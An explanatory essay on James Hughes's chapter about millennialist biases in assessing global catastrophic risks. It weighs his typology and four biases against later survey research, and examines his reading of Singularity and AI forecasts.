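# James Hughes on millennialist biases in judging apocalyptic technological threats

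## Hughes's chapter and its types of millennialism

*Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* is an essay by the American sociologist James Hughes on how people habitually think about the end of the world. It was published in 2008 as chapter 4 of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković for Oxford University Press. Most of the book covers individual hazards, such as asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and artificial intelligence, while Hughes writes about the people who assess them.

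Hughes argues that people in many cultures have for thousands of years expected a ruined world to give way to a perfect one, and that the same expectation influences modern forecasts about technology, including those by people who consider themselves strictly scientific. It leads them to over- or underestimate catastrophic risks and to adopt attitudes that hinder efforts to reduce them. Hughes does not conclude that the fears are baseless. In his abstract for *Millennial Tendencies*, he notes that critics sometimes dismiss talk of such risks as hysteria, and he proposes to separate the grounded assessments from their "psycho-cultural baggage". In the chapter, he calls nuclear war an "all-too-real possibility" and distinguishes fear of it from fear of a prophesied supernatural end.

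Hughes was criticising his own side, as several of the forecasts he examines come from transhumanist circles. He taught health policy at Trinity College in Connecticut and was executive director of the World Transhumanist Association, whose members hold that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. He had also lived briefly as a Buddhist monk in Sri Lanka, and the chapter discusses Buddhist prophecy at length. Readers interested in transhumanism soon noticed the essay, and Lincoln Cannon (2008) had recommended it by April of that year in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism*. Hughes also gave a half-hour lecture on the theme, *Avoiding Millennialist Cognitive Biases* (2008), at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford.

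### From handguns to extinction

The chapter opens with the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who proposed in 1987 that cultural orientations such as egalitarianism and individualism frame how people see technological risks. Two people can read the same facts about a nuclear plant and disagree about the danger because they disagree about how society should work. Hughes cites later studies that support the idea, but notes that most deal with "relatively mundane risks", such as handguns, nuclear power, genetically modified food and radiation from mobile phones. When people consider threats to the future of the species, he claims, "a different and deeper set of cognitive biases" affects their judgment.

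The argument depends mostly on that second step, which has less evidence behind it than the first. Researchers had measured how culture shapes opinions about guns and reactors, but Hughes offers no comparable measurements for the claim about extinction. Instead, he draws on history, finding the same few patterns in a long series of religious and political movements and then comparing those movements with present-day hopes and fears about technology.

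### Three routes to the perfect age

Hughes defines millennialism as the expectation that the present world will perish and be replaced by a perfect one, with a redeemer who casts down the evil and raises up the righteous. The word comes from the Latin for a thousand. The theologian Jayne Svenungsson explains in *Millenarianism* (2022) that in chapter 20 of the Book of Revelation, Satan is bound for a thousand years while the Christian martyrs return to life and reign with Christ. Scholars have long used the term more broadly. The *Critical Dictionary of Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements* (CDAMM, 2021) also applies it to secular movements, especially those that draw on religious themes.

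Hughes takes three terms from Christian theology and redefines them. Theologians use "pre" and "post" to say whether Christ returns before or after the thousand years. Hughes instead sorts the positions by the part that people play in bringing about the perfect age.

Premillennialism is the belief that things must get terrible before the perfect age comes, and that people cannot change this course. In the Christian version, the Antichrist presides over a time of Tribulations, God rescues the righteous in the Rapture, and Christ returns to defeat evil and found his kingdom on Earth. Many Americans know the story from Hal Lindsey's *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970) or the *Left Behind* novels by Tim LaHaye and Jerry Jenkins. Believers can only try to save as many souls as possible before the end. Hughes finds a similar resignation in the Buddhist idea of mappo, a degenerate age in which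 enlightenment is almost out of reach and people can only hope that beings who attained it long ago will bring them to a Pure Land. The Japanese monk Nichiren (1222–1282) founded a lasting school based on the idea of mappo.

Hughes's secular example of premillennialism is classical Marxism, or one common reading of it. On this reading, capitalism and new machinery will impoverish everyone, dissolve older identities and unite the workers in revolution through impersonal forces. Revolutionaries need only explain the process to the workers. Hughes adds that the explanation helps hasten the outcome, so the example doesn't quite fit premillennial fatalism.

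Hughes also makes a mistake about religious history. He says that some followers of dispensationalism, a Protestant doctrine of the 1830s, became "Millerites" under the influence of the lay scholar William Miller. CDAMM's *Premillennialism* distinguishes the two movements. Miller believed that biblical prophecy described the course of ordinary history, and he calculated from the Book of Daniel that Jesus would return in 1843 or 1844. John Nelson Darby, who developed dispensationalism, taught that prophecy revealed nothing about the present age, so believers could not use current events to work out dates. The mistake has little effect on Hughes's typology, because both men were premillennialists. After the founding of Israel in 1948, many premillennialists also returned to matching news events with scripture, as Hughes describes Lindsey's readers doing.

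Amillennialism is the belief that the perfect age has already begun in an existing institution or movement, even though bad things still happen. Hughes's main example is the early Catholic Church, which adopted Augustine's view that the Millennium was the age of the Church itself and condemned premillennialism as heresy. A more radical example is the Oneida Community in upstate New York (1848–1881). Its founder, John Humphrey Noyes, dated the Second Coming to the year 70 and concluded that believers should live as if they were already in the Kingdom of Heaven, without monogamy or private property. The secular counterparts are orthodox Communists and Maoists outside the Soviet Union and China, who believed Stalin's or Mao's regime was a paradise that all humanity would one day share.

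Hughes's weakest pairing is Augustine with Stalin's admirers. Both placed the decisive event in the past or present, but Augustine, in Svenungsson's reading of *City of God*, ruled out a perfect society on Earth for as long as history lasts. He took the thousand years as an allusion to the time between Christ's first and second comings, and saw history as a continuing struggle between the heavenly city and the earthly one. A Communist in Paris who thought that paradise had arrived in Moscow believed nearly the opposite.

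Post-millennialism is the belief that people must achieve certain things before the perfect age can come. Hughes includes both the progressive theologies of the Social Gospel, with their campaigns against slavery and alcohol, and present-day far-right movements that want Christian rule. Svenungsson also connects post-millennialism with the fight against slavery and the founding of schools and colleges in nineteenth-century America.

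Hughes's most detailed post-millennial example is Buddhist. In the Pali scriptures, humanity recoils from an apocalyptic war and builds a civilisation in which people live for thousands of years and marry at an average age of 500. Wishing trees in the public squares supply whatever anyone needs. The next Buddha, Maitreya, receives the property of the state from a righteous king only after people have built this civilisation. The secular example is Leninism, in which history is more or less on course but the working class may wander for centuries unless a revolutionary vanguard leads it.

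| Type | How the perfect age comes | Religious examples | Secular example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premillennialism | After a time of horrors, on a course that people cannot alter | *Left Behind* Christianity; mappo | Classical Marxism |
| Amillennialism | It has already begun in an existing institution or movement | The Church on Augustine's reading; Oneida | Foreign admirers of Stalin or Mao |
| Post-millennialism | Once people have achieved certain things | The Social Gospel; the Maitreya prophecy | Leninism |

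Marxism is the secular example in every row. This is possible because Hughes is classifying attitudes, and a single movement can include people who wait for a historical change, people who think it has already arrived and people who try to hasten it.

### Leaders, rebels and two kinds of ending

Hughes uses two further terms for cases in which human action, magical or revolutionary, is central. Messianism is the belief that one leader, group or project has a unique role in bringing the perfect age. His examples include the Mahdi, the awaited redeemer of Islamic tradition, and the many Arab leaders who claimed that title or whose followers claimed it for them, most recently Osama bin Laden. He finds a milder form in national legends, such as those that George Washington could not tell a lie and that Mao was a Moses who led his people on a Long March. Hughes uses millenarianism for the belief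 that violently smashing the old order will help bring the perfect age, which many rebel peasants held in fifteenth- and sixteenth-century Europe.

The last pair, utopianism and apocalypticism, concerns how history ends. Hughes defines utopianism as the belief that history is inevitably heading for a wonderful outcome, and he includes the Enlightenment's faith in progress. He defines apocalypticism as the expectation of a cataclysm that may end history, with nothing better after it. Expecting very bad events is not enough to meet this definition, since most millennialists see such events as only a prelude to good ones.

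On that definition, few apocalyptic faiths have ever existed. Even Ragnarok, the Norse myth in which gods and humans are defeated and the Earth is destroyed, ends with a new earth, a new sun and a few survivors living in peace. Hughes thinks this is because a promise of something better motivates people far more than a guaranteed bad end. Such hope also helped to mobilise people for reform, and he counts the American civil rights movement among its results. Movements that relied on supernatural means could end in disaster, as the Ghost Dance did for the Sioux. The idea of an end with no redemption became popular only in secular times, above all after the invention of nuclear weapons. Hughes says most scientists now hold a long-term version of this idea, because they see no way for intelligent life to survive the heat death of the universe.

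Other works use several of these terms differently. CDAMM treats "millenarianism" as a near-synonym of "millennialism", with no implication of violence. CDAMM's *Apocalypticism* (2021) notes that "apocalypse" in critical scholarship often means a disclosure or vision. Svenungsson includes the triumph of the good in apocalypticism, while Hughes's definition leaves it out.

These terms distinguish beliefs about whether the outcome will be good or bad and whether people can affect it. Utopians expect a good outcome and apocalyptics a bad one. Premillennialists believe people cannot affect the outcome, post-millennialists believe they can, and messianists believe one leader or group can. Hughes then describes four biases that come from these beliefs, two about the outcome and two about human agency.

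The two questions are not quite independent in his scheme, since he defines a utopian as someone who expects an *inevitable* good outcome, which answers both. The scheme also has no name for the belief that a catastrophe is coming but people can prevent it. Catherine Wessinger, a scholar of religion whose categories CDAMM recommends for comparing cultures, calls this avertive millennialism. In her version, the right human response wards off the disaster and can also bring salvation. Most people who work on catastrophic risks believe something close to this, without the salvation.

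### How wide the category can be

Hughes calls the millennial impulse "pancultural". He says that Chinese peasants who followed a would-be Maitreya, early Muslims who heard that the Last Judgement was near, and French peasants who left their fields for a prophet had many features in common. Specialists have collected many examples that support him. CDAMM lists the Mahdi; the Hindu expectation that Kalki, a future incarnation of Vishnu, will separate the righteous from the wicked; and the Buddhist secret societies that helped to topple China's Mongol dynasty in the fourteenth century. Richard Landes (2011) wrote a cross-cultural study of such movements, and Wessinger especially praised its treatment of Marx and of Russian communism as secular millennialism.

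Hughes's three main labels apply less well outside Christianity. CDAMM restricts premillennialism and post-millennialism to Christian beliefs. For general use, Wessinger substitutes "catastrophic" millennialism, in which the present order must fall first, and "progressive" millennialism, in which people work to improve society. These terms come close to Hughes's meanings without referring to Christ's return, so the objection is mostly to the names he uses.

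A more serious objection concerns the secular cases. Ben Jones (2022), in *The Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought*, revives the arguments of two critics from the 1960s. The political theorist Judith Shklar denied that communism was millennial, because it promised no eternal salvation. The philosopher Hans Blumenberg pointed out that Christians await an event that breaks into history from outside, whereas believers in progress expect something they already see at work to continue. He also suspected that people drew such comparisons to discredit modern ideas. Svenungsson reports continuing debate over whether totalitarian ideologies descend from the Bible.

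Jones himself objects to the logic of inferring Revelation's influence from images of catastrophe. Writers under that influence will use such images, but so may other writers, just as a sprinkler rather than rain may have wet a neighbour's driveway. He cites two scholars who heard an echo of Revelation when President George W. Bush said in 2001 that terrorists might burrow deeper into caves. The simpler explanation is that the Taliban were hiding in caves. Jones would study only secular thinkers who explicitly mention apocalyptic texts, figures or ideas, as Friedrich Engels did when he praised the Reformation preacher Thomas Müntzer.

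Much of Hughes's political material would fail that test, since he relies on resemblance alone. But his thesis differs from the one Jones attacks, because an impulse common to all cultures could have moved Lenin even if Lenin owed nothing to the Book of Revelation. His argument still has a gap. A person may dread a catastrophe because of a millennial impulse or because the evidence for it is good, and the dread looks much the same from outside. Telling which it is requires examining the evidence about the catastrophe, and Hughes says outright that this is not the purpose of his essay.

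## The four biases and how each distorts a judgement of risk

Near the end of his chapter in Bostrom and Ćirković's book, Hughes names the four biases: utopian optimism, apocalyptic pessimism, messianism and fatalist passivity. He calls the first two the "manic and depressive errors" of millennialism. Fatalist passivity is the conviction that human action cannot affect what is coming.

Hughes gives each bias only a sentence or so and doesn't explain how it affects an estimate of risk. An invented example, not from his chapter, may show how. Suppose a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening this century, and broad public action, such as new laws and a treaty, would cut the chance to 6%. Suppose too that the action is worth its cost only if it removes at least 3 percentage points of risk. It removes 4, so it is worth doing. The table gives possible figures for someone with each bias. It assumes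 that the optimist and the pessimist both know the action would remove two-fifths of the risk, however large the risk is.

| Who is judging | Chance without action | Chance with action | Gain expected from public action | Likely conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone well informed | 10% | 6% | 4 points | Supports it |
| Utopian optimist | 1% | 0.6% | 0.4 points | Thinks it a waste of money |
| Apocalyptic pessimist | 90% | 54% | 36 points | Supports it at almost any price |
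| Fatalist | 10% | 10% | None | Waits |
| Messianist | 10% | 6%, thanks to one group | None without that group | Supports only the group |

The optimist starts with too low an estimate of the risk. A person who thinks history is bound to end well has little reason to look for ways it might not, and so neglects cheap precautions.

The pessimist gets the same figure wrong in the other direction, and would pay up to nine times what the action is worth. Since budgets are limited, overspending like this usually means neglecting something else. Hughes offers a possible example from American public health. After the attacks of September 2001, he argues, apocalyptic fears of bioterrorism helped to draw money and attention towards attacks that were relatively unlikely. Pandemic flu and other emerging diseases, which he thought both more likely and deadlier, received less. He also blames neoconservatives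 and biotechnology lobbies, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of fear. Hughes wonders, too, whether governments had too little apocalyptic anxiety about new plagues, which seems more plausible since COVID-19.

A fatalist may have the right starting figure and still see no point in acting. Christians who expect the Rapture and concentrate on saving souls act sensibly, given what they believe about the future. A messianist may have both figures right but be wrong about who produces the improvement. If the favoured group could remove only 1 of the 4 points by itself, supporters who give all their money and trust to that group leave the other 3 in place.

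One person can have several of these biases at once. A premillennialist is both a pessimist and a fatalist, and in the example would put the risk at 90% with or without the treaty.

### Do all four undervalue collective action?

Hughes writes that all four biases lead people to underestimate how much collective action could do to bring about a good future or prevent a catastrophe. A common symptom is dismissing politics and state action as irrelevant to the outcome.

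For the fatalist, the claim is true by definition. It also fits a utopian who thinks the good outcome is inevitable, though Hughes's own history complicates this. Earlier in the chapter, he says expectations of utopia helped motivate people to take risks together "against large odds". Those people presumably believed both that victory was coming and that they had to fight for it.

The claim is weakest for the pessimist, who in the example overvalues public action. Several of the apocalyptics in Hughes's chapter are political campaigners. The ETC Group, a lobbying organisation, warned in 2003 that nanotechnology could cause a global catastrophe and called for a government moratorium. The activist Jeremy Rifkin built coalitions of religious and secular opponents of biotechnology. Hughes is unsympathetic to both, but neither had given up on the state. He also says that apocalyptic anxiety motivated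 some of the work to fix the Year 2000 computer bug, on which governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars. Pessimism seems to lead to withdrawal mainly when it is combined with fatalism.

Hughes anticipates the objection that messianists often recruit many followers. He answers that they want public approval for their own mission, not popular support for a policy. This is fair, but it narrows the claim, because messianists can value collective action very highly as long as they are leading it.

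Hughes's list also omits the bias of expecting too much of collective action. Someone might believe that the treaty in the example would cut the risk from 10% to zero, and then stop looking for other protection. Post-millennialists, who think that human achievements will bring the perfect age, seem especially prone to this mistake.

### When the extreme judgement is correct

Hughes allows that a realistic assessment sometimes justifies great optimism or great pessimism. He calls apocalyptic anxiety during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 "entirely warranted", but calls the hopes for a new world order as the Cold War ended only "understandable". Some individuals, such as Gandhi, Einstein and Hitler, do have a unique role in history. Fatalism about a gamma-ray burst from colliding neutron stars or black holes is also correct, because humanity would be helpless against it.

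This caveat makes the list hard to apply. In the worked example, we could easily tell who was biased because we knew the true figures. Nobody has such figures for the risks that Hughes cares about, so we cannot tell from the list whether a person who puts the chance of disaster at 90% is biased or well informed. Hughes concedes that people can accept his four categories and still disagree about whether a particular assessment fits one of them.

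The list is therefore easy to misuse in an argument. One can call anyone who is alarmed an apocalyptic, anyone who is calm a utopian, anyone who thinks a problem is intractable a fatalist, and anyone who thinks a small expert team could solve it a messianist. These labels have no bearing on whether the person is right. Hughes intends the categories mainly as prompts for checking one's own reasoning, which is a more modest and defensible use.

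Researchers can, however, test part of Hughes's psychological claim without knowing the true size of any risk. If ideas about the end of the world affect judgement as he says, people who hold different ideas about it should respond differently to the same danger.

### Measuring beliefs about the end

Hughes had no such measurements in 2008, but the psychologist Matthew Billet and three co-authors have since provided some. In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* (2026), they report six pilot studies with 2,079 participants and a survey of 1,409 American adults, for which they published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. They recruited Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people.

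In *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans and predict responses to existential hazards*, Petrova (2026) describes pilot surveys of students and the general public in Canada and the United States that produced a questionnaire called the End of World Beliefs Scale. It measures five things: how near the end seems, whether humans will cause it, whether a divine or supernatural force will cause it, how much personal control the respondent feels over it, and whether it will ultimately be good or bad. Earlier researchers had mostly asked only whether people thought the end was near. The wider scale suits Hughes's argument better because the biases he describes also depend on who controls the outcome and what follows it.

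In the main survey, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five categories of risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants said how severe the risk was, how much of it they would tolerate, and whether they would support extreme action against it. *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End In Their Lifetime* (Felton, 2026) lists three such actions: devoting 10% of American GDP to addressing the risk, imposing martial law, and completely overthrowing the government and social order.

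About 29% of the participants agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. Billet told DW, for *American apocalypse* (2026), that some people take "the end of the world" to mean human extinction or the destruction of the planet, while others take it to mean the collapse of civilisation or its transformation, sometimes into a utopia. Evangelicals and Muslims were the most inclined to expect a divine cause and to view the end positively. Nonreligious participants scored low on both, but agreed with everyone else that humans have a part in the fate of the species.

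Two results fit Hughes's account of fatalism. People who thought a divine force would cause the end were less willing to support extreme action against the risk they had read about. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now* reports that those who felt some personal control were more willing to accept dramatic government interventions.

His wider claim about collective action is less well supported. People who thought the end was near judged the risks more severe and gave *more* support to extreme action. Billet takes this as evidence against earlier research suggesting that apocalyptic believers care less about the future. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports the same pattern among people who thought humans were causing the end. They resemble the pessimist in the worked example, who if anything wants to do too much.

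The researchers were also puzzled that people who thought the end would be a good thing tolerated more risk yet gave more support to extreme action. Matthew Gabriele, a historian of medieval apocalyptic thought, called this "a little counterintuitive" in an interview for Nautilus' *What Doomsday Prophecies Say About Us*. Billet and his colleagues checked whether religious fundamentalism or conspiratorial thinking could explain it, and neither did.

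Hughes's chapter suggests a possible explanation. Support for martial law or revolution is an odd measure of a wish to prevent disaster, since a person might want either for its own sake. Millenarians, in his sense, would look forward to the end and also support overthrowing the government, because they expect violence to hasten the perfect age. The puzzling result would fit Hughes's scheme quite well if it came mostly from the question about revolution, but would remain unexplained if it came from the question about spending.

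The effects were moderate. StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, and about 16% in how much risk they would tolerate. StudyFinds misleadingly contrasts this with less than 6% for political conservatism. The passage that Felton quotes from the paper shows that the 6% is the share of variation in the beliefs that politics explains, not in the risk judgements.

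The data are also correlational, because people were randomly assigned a risk to read about but brought their own beliefs about the end of the world. The associations remained when the researchers controlled for neuroticism, conservatism and other traits, but some unmeasured trait could still produce both the beliefs and the attitudes to risk.

*Belief in Divine (Versus Human) Control of Earth Affects Perceived Threat of Climate Change* (2024) analyses a national survey of 5,321 people, in which those who believed that God would not allow humans to destroy the Earth were less concerned about climate change. It also reports a preregistered experiment with 3,333 people that manipulated whether they believed God or humans control the climate. The manipulation changed how severe participants thought climate change was and how much they thought policy was needed, and it reduced their demand for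 climate information from a government agency. The belief that God protects the Earth combines two of Hughes's biases, because it implies that action is both useless and unnecessary.

Beliefs about the end times are less consistently related to climate attitudes. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity on climate change risk perception* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed and cites a study of young evangelicals for whom the apocalypse meant a possible renewal. These studies also deal with fatalism about God, but Hughes is at least as interested in secular people who think history or technology follows a fixed course. A question about divine causes cannot identify them.

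### Does talk of doom make people give up?

Randle and Eckersley (2015), in *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses*, surveyed 2,073 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia in early 2013. 54% thought there was at least a 50% chance that "our existing way of life" would end within 100 years, and 24% thought there was at least a 50% chance that humans would be wiped out.

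Participants also said whether they agreed with statements representing three responses to a threatening future. Randle and Eckersley call these nihilism, fundamentalism and activism, and wrote a strong and a weak statement for each. The table gives the share of people who agreed with each strong statement, grouped by how likely they thought the two disasters were.

| Strong statement, paraphrased | Way of life ends: under 50% | Way of life ends: 50% or more | Extinction: under 50% | Extinction: 50% or more |
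|---|---|---|---|---|
| The future is grim, so we must look after ourselves and our loved ones (nihilism) | 42% | 52% | 44% | 60% |
| We face a final conflict between good and evil (fundamentalism) | 27% | 44% | 29% | 58% |
| We must transform our worldview and way of life (activism) | 77% | 79% | 78% | 77% |

The psychologist Steven Pinker cites this survey as evidence that warnings of catastrophe lead to resignation. He points out that a majority of those who thought our way of life would probably end agreed with the nihilist statement. "If humanity is screwed, why sacrifice anything to reduce potential risks?" he asks. In Hughes's terms, Pinker is saying that apocalyptic pessimism leads to fatalist passivity.

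The majority that Pinker mentions is the 52% in the table, but 42% of the less worried people agreed with the same statement, a difference of 10 points. The statement also begins by asserting that the world's future looks grim, which worried people are more likely to accept whatever they intend to do about it. Participants could agree with more than one statement, and 79% of the people Pinker describes also agreed that we must transform our way of life. At least 31% therefore agreed with both, so looking after one's family is evidently compatible with wanting large changes in society.

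Émile P. Torres, a philosopher then publishing as Phil Torres, replied to Pinker in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*. Torres argues that fear can also be a great motivator, and that worry about the end of the world may lead people to fly less, donate, vote differently or study the problem, as it did for Torres. Torres adds that many researchers on catastrophic risk have thought about the psychological effects of their subject and deliberately emphasise hope.

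Randle and Eckersley's figures give little support to Torres's side either. If fear moved people to act, worried respondents should have agreed more with the activist statement than others did, but the difference was small. Agreement was high in every group, perhaps because it is easy to tell a pollster that the world must change. Randle and Eckersley take a middle position, suggesting in *Many fear the worst for humanity* that a high perception of risk could drive a much greater effort against global threats or erode people's faith in society and government.

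The largest difference in the table is in belief in a final conflict between good and evil, which has little to do with resignation. People who thought extinction at least as likely as not were twice as likely as the others to hold this belief. Hughes proposed a similar association between estimates of catastrophe and old stories about the end of the world. The difference doesn't show whether the belief or the estimate comes first, since people who already expect Armageddon have an obvious reason to give a high figure for extinction.

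Billet's survey is more informative about Pinker's argument because it covered specific costly measures. Respondents who thought the end was near supported more of them, the opposite of what Pinker would predict. Billet still shares some of Pinker's concern. He says in the UBC release that dread of a climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation to tackle climate change, although his survey did not test this.

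## How Hughes reads the Singularity and AI, and the replies

Hughes's main modern example of millennialism is the Singularity, a predicted point at which greater-than-human machine intelligence makes the future unpredictable. People who build plans or hopes around it are called Singularitarians. Hughes takes his outline from *Radical Evolution*, in which the journalist Joel Garreau describes three possible futures called Heaven, Hell and Prevail. Garreau relies mainly on the inventor Ray Kurzweil for the Heaven scenario and on Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, for Hell.

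### The Singularity as a Rapture

Hughes traces the idea of the Singularity to a 1993 paper by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. Physicists use "singularity" for the middle of a black hole, where they cannot say how the laws of nature will behave. Vinge argued that machines more intelligent than people would make human affairs equally unpredictable. In the paper, reproduced in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, he compares the change to the step from animals to humans and foresees "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". According to Hughes, Vinge expected self-willed artificial intelligence by 2023, with either apocalyptic or millennial consequences.

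Kurzweil is much more optimistic. He starts from Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every 18 months. At that rate, the number grows about a thousandfold in 15 years and a millionfold in 30. He finds similar trends in genetics, miniaturisation and telecommunications, and calls the pattern the law of accelerating returns. He predicts that trillions of tiny robots will extend people's brains, and that people will eventually upload their minds into machines. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives his dates as 2029 for an AI that can do everything a human can, and 2045 for the Singularity, when merging with machines will have multiplied human intelligence a billionfold.

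Hughes explains that some people call the Singularity the "Techno-rapture" because early adopters of life-extending technology will survive long enough to upload themselves, while the rest of humanity may be left behind, like the unbelievers in the *Left Behind* novels. He finds this story most explicit in the work of the computer scientist Hans Moravec, who expects robots to supersede humanity. Moravec writes that whoever falls behind the neighbours "is likely to be eaten", and that humans who stay too long on Earth may routinely meet this fate. Hughes reads this as tribulation and damnation for late adopters.

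That is a fair reading of the passage, but Moravec's books are less grim as a whole. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Robert Geraci (2010) notes that Moravec also promised humans a "comfortable tribalism", rather like the Garden of Eden, followed by immortality in cyberspace.

Hughes next argues that most Singularitarians are fatalistic, in that they treat technological innovation as independent of human action and doubt that wars, bans, energy crises or incompetence could stop it. Kurzweil insists that the trends he describes continued unhindered through wars, plagues and depressions. Hughes cites several writers on technology who reply that Kurzweil ignores trends that stalled because designs failed or people were slow to adopt new technology.

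Even a steady trend may depend on people. Armstrong and Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), attribute the regularity of Moore's Law to the work of many engineers, whose efforts average out. After considering how history might have gone differently, they conclude that the law depended mainly on a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes. The wars and depressions Kurzweil cites evidently did not remove those conditions, but something else could. Armstrong and Sotala add that faster computers will produce human-level AI on schedule only if building it requires no new insight, and that forecasters often fail to argue for this assumption.

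### Kurzweil and Joy

Joy expected much the same technologies as Kurzweil, at about the same time, but they frightened him. In an essay for *Wired* in April 2000, he argued that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology posed a new kind of danger because their products could copy themselves. An escaped bioweapon, unlike a gun, could multiply and spread without further human help. Joy called on the world to give up these technologies voluntarily.

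Hughes calls Joy a techno-millennial "apostate" but stresses how much he still had in common with Kurzweil. Both were entrepreneurs who distrusted regulation, and in 2005 they campaigned together against publishing a flu genome. Hughes sees Kurzweil as the utopian and Joy as the apocalyptic version of the same worldview.

The pairing is suggestive, but it doesn't show that millennialism produced the worldview. Two people who had studied the same trends might also agree about the timing but disagree about the outcome, because they had much less evidence about it. Joy also wasn't a fatalist, since he thought people could refuse to build the dangerous technologies.

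### The charge against the Singularity Institute

Hughes also criticized the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, headed by the self-taught philosopher Eliezer Yudkowsky, which wanted to ensure that the first superintelligent machine would be friendly to humans. In a 2012 article for the journal *Zygon*, he called the institute the "messianic" version of Singularitarianism and described its effort to build a machine protector as magical thinking.

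Hughes says in the same 2012 article that he had made this argument in the 2008 chapter. But the printed chapter doesn't mention Yudkowsky or the institute in its text or references, although Yudkowsky wrote the next chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's book. Cannon's summary of the version online in April 2008 includes a warning about "exclusive messianism" but doesn't mention the institute either. Hughes may have been remembering an unpublished draft.

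The institute did fit his definition, because it gave a small group of programmers a unique role in history. Whether this was an error depends on whether the first superintelligence would determine everything that followed, which is a technical question. Yudkowsky's later position fits less well. He and Nate Soares published a book in 2025, as the science writer Philip Ball notes in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), and its title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes no exception for well-meaning builders.

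### Do forecasters expect to be saved in time?

Hughes suspects that hope influences the dates people predict. He writes that most predictions of "electronic transcendence" fall within the predictor's expected lifespan, and cites Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who suggests that this reflects a bias towards optimism. People who hope that machines will save them from death have a motive to believe that the machines will arrive in time.

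Kelly's evidence was weaker than Hughes's "most" implies. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a post on his blog The Technium, Kelly traced the idea to a 1993 talk by Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. Maes compared people's predicted dates for mind uploading with the years in which they would turn 70. According to a colleague, the two matched in every case, but Maes did not keep the data. Kelly then collected forecasts of the Singularity himself. Half fell within the forecaster's lifetime, on the generous assumption that everyone lives to 100. He also suggested that people find it hard to imagine the world after they are gone, which would explain the pattern without appealing to fear of death.

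Armstrong and Sotala tested the idea on a larger collection of AI predictions, which researchers at the Singularity Institute had assembled. It contained 257 predictions made since 1950, and 95 of them included a timeline. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of those. If forecasters expected rescue at the last moment, their predicted dates should have clustered around their expected year of death, but only 12 of the 55 (22%) fell within five years of it.

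AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a different test on a later version of the data. Older people have less time left, so wishful thinking should make them predict a shorter wait. The correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero.

These tests check whether predicted dates fall near the end of the forecaster's life, so they don't quite address Hughes's claim that the dates fall within it. If everyone lives to 80, 31 of the 65 predictions in the collection fell within the forecaster's lifetime. Even a clear majority would have shown little, because a 30-year-old who expects human-level AI in 40 years expects to see it, however he feels about dying. AI Impacts leaves open the possibility that wishful thinking affects forecasts of uploading or the Singularity, since human-level AI would not by itself save anybody's life.

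The data contain better evidence of another habit. Forecasters often place human-level AI 10 to 25 years away, which makes their work sound important while leaving little chance that events will refute them during their careers. Katja Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, published Armstrong's breakdown by group:

| Group | Predictions 10–25 years ahead | Predictions more than 75 years ahead |
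|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The figures are based on few predictions. People who think general AI is near also have more reason to work on it, so the difference between the researchers may partly reflect who chose the field. Grace wrote mainly to correct an earlier comparison of experts with non-experts, which depended on a misread spreadsheet column.

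### How the forecasts have turned out

Vinge expected a self-willed machine by 2023, but that year passed without one. Kurzweil's dates are still in the future. In 2010 he scored his own past predictions as 86% accurate, though *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that some independent estimates were much lower.

Earlier forecasters had also set dates too soon. By 2012, 15 of the predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's collection had already failed. Most of these were made before the "AI winter" of the 1980s and 1990s, when funding and interest declined. These forecasters had looked about as far ahead as later ones, so Armstrong and Sotala suspected that recent predictions suffered from the same biases.

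The failed forecasts fit Hughes's suspicion about optimism, but counting them cannot show whether forecasters as a group lean towards optimism. A forecast that is too early fails when its date passes, while nobody can show that a forecast was too late until the predicted machine exists, so the count includes only forecasts that were too early.

### Does sounding religious count against a forecast?

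Geraci offers the most detailed comparison with religion. He calls the ideas of Moravec, Kurzweil and like-minded authors "Apocalyptic AI". Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers thought that God would soon replace a corrupt world with a perfect kingdom, which the saved would enter in glorified bodies. In Apocalyptic AI, the weak and mortal body is the source of misery, technological evolution replaces God's plan, uploaded minds live forever in cyberspace, and computers resurrect the dead by simulating them.

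Geraci supports the comparison with evidence from Japan, where Shinto and Buddhist traditions allow objects to be sacred. Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when factories introduced early industrial robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. Geraci concludes that religion affects how a culture develops and receives technology. This is better evidence of influence than resemblance alone, but it is not evidence about when machines will surpass people, and Geraci does not claim that it is. He thinks the religious content deserves public debate whether or not the forecasts are plausible, partly because it affects which research gets funded.

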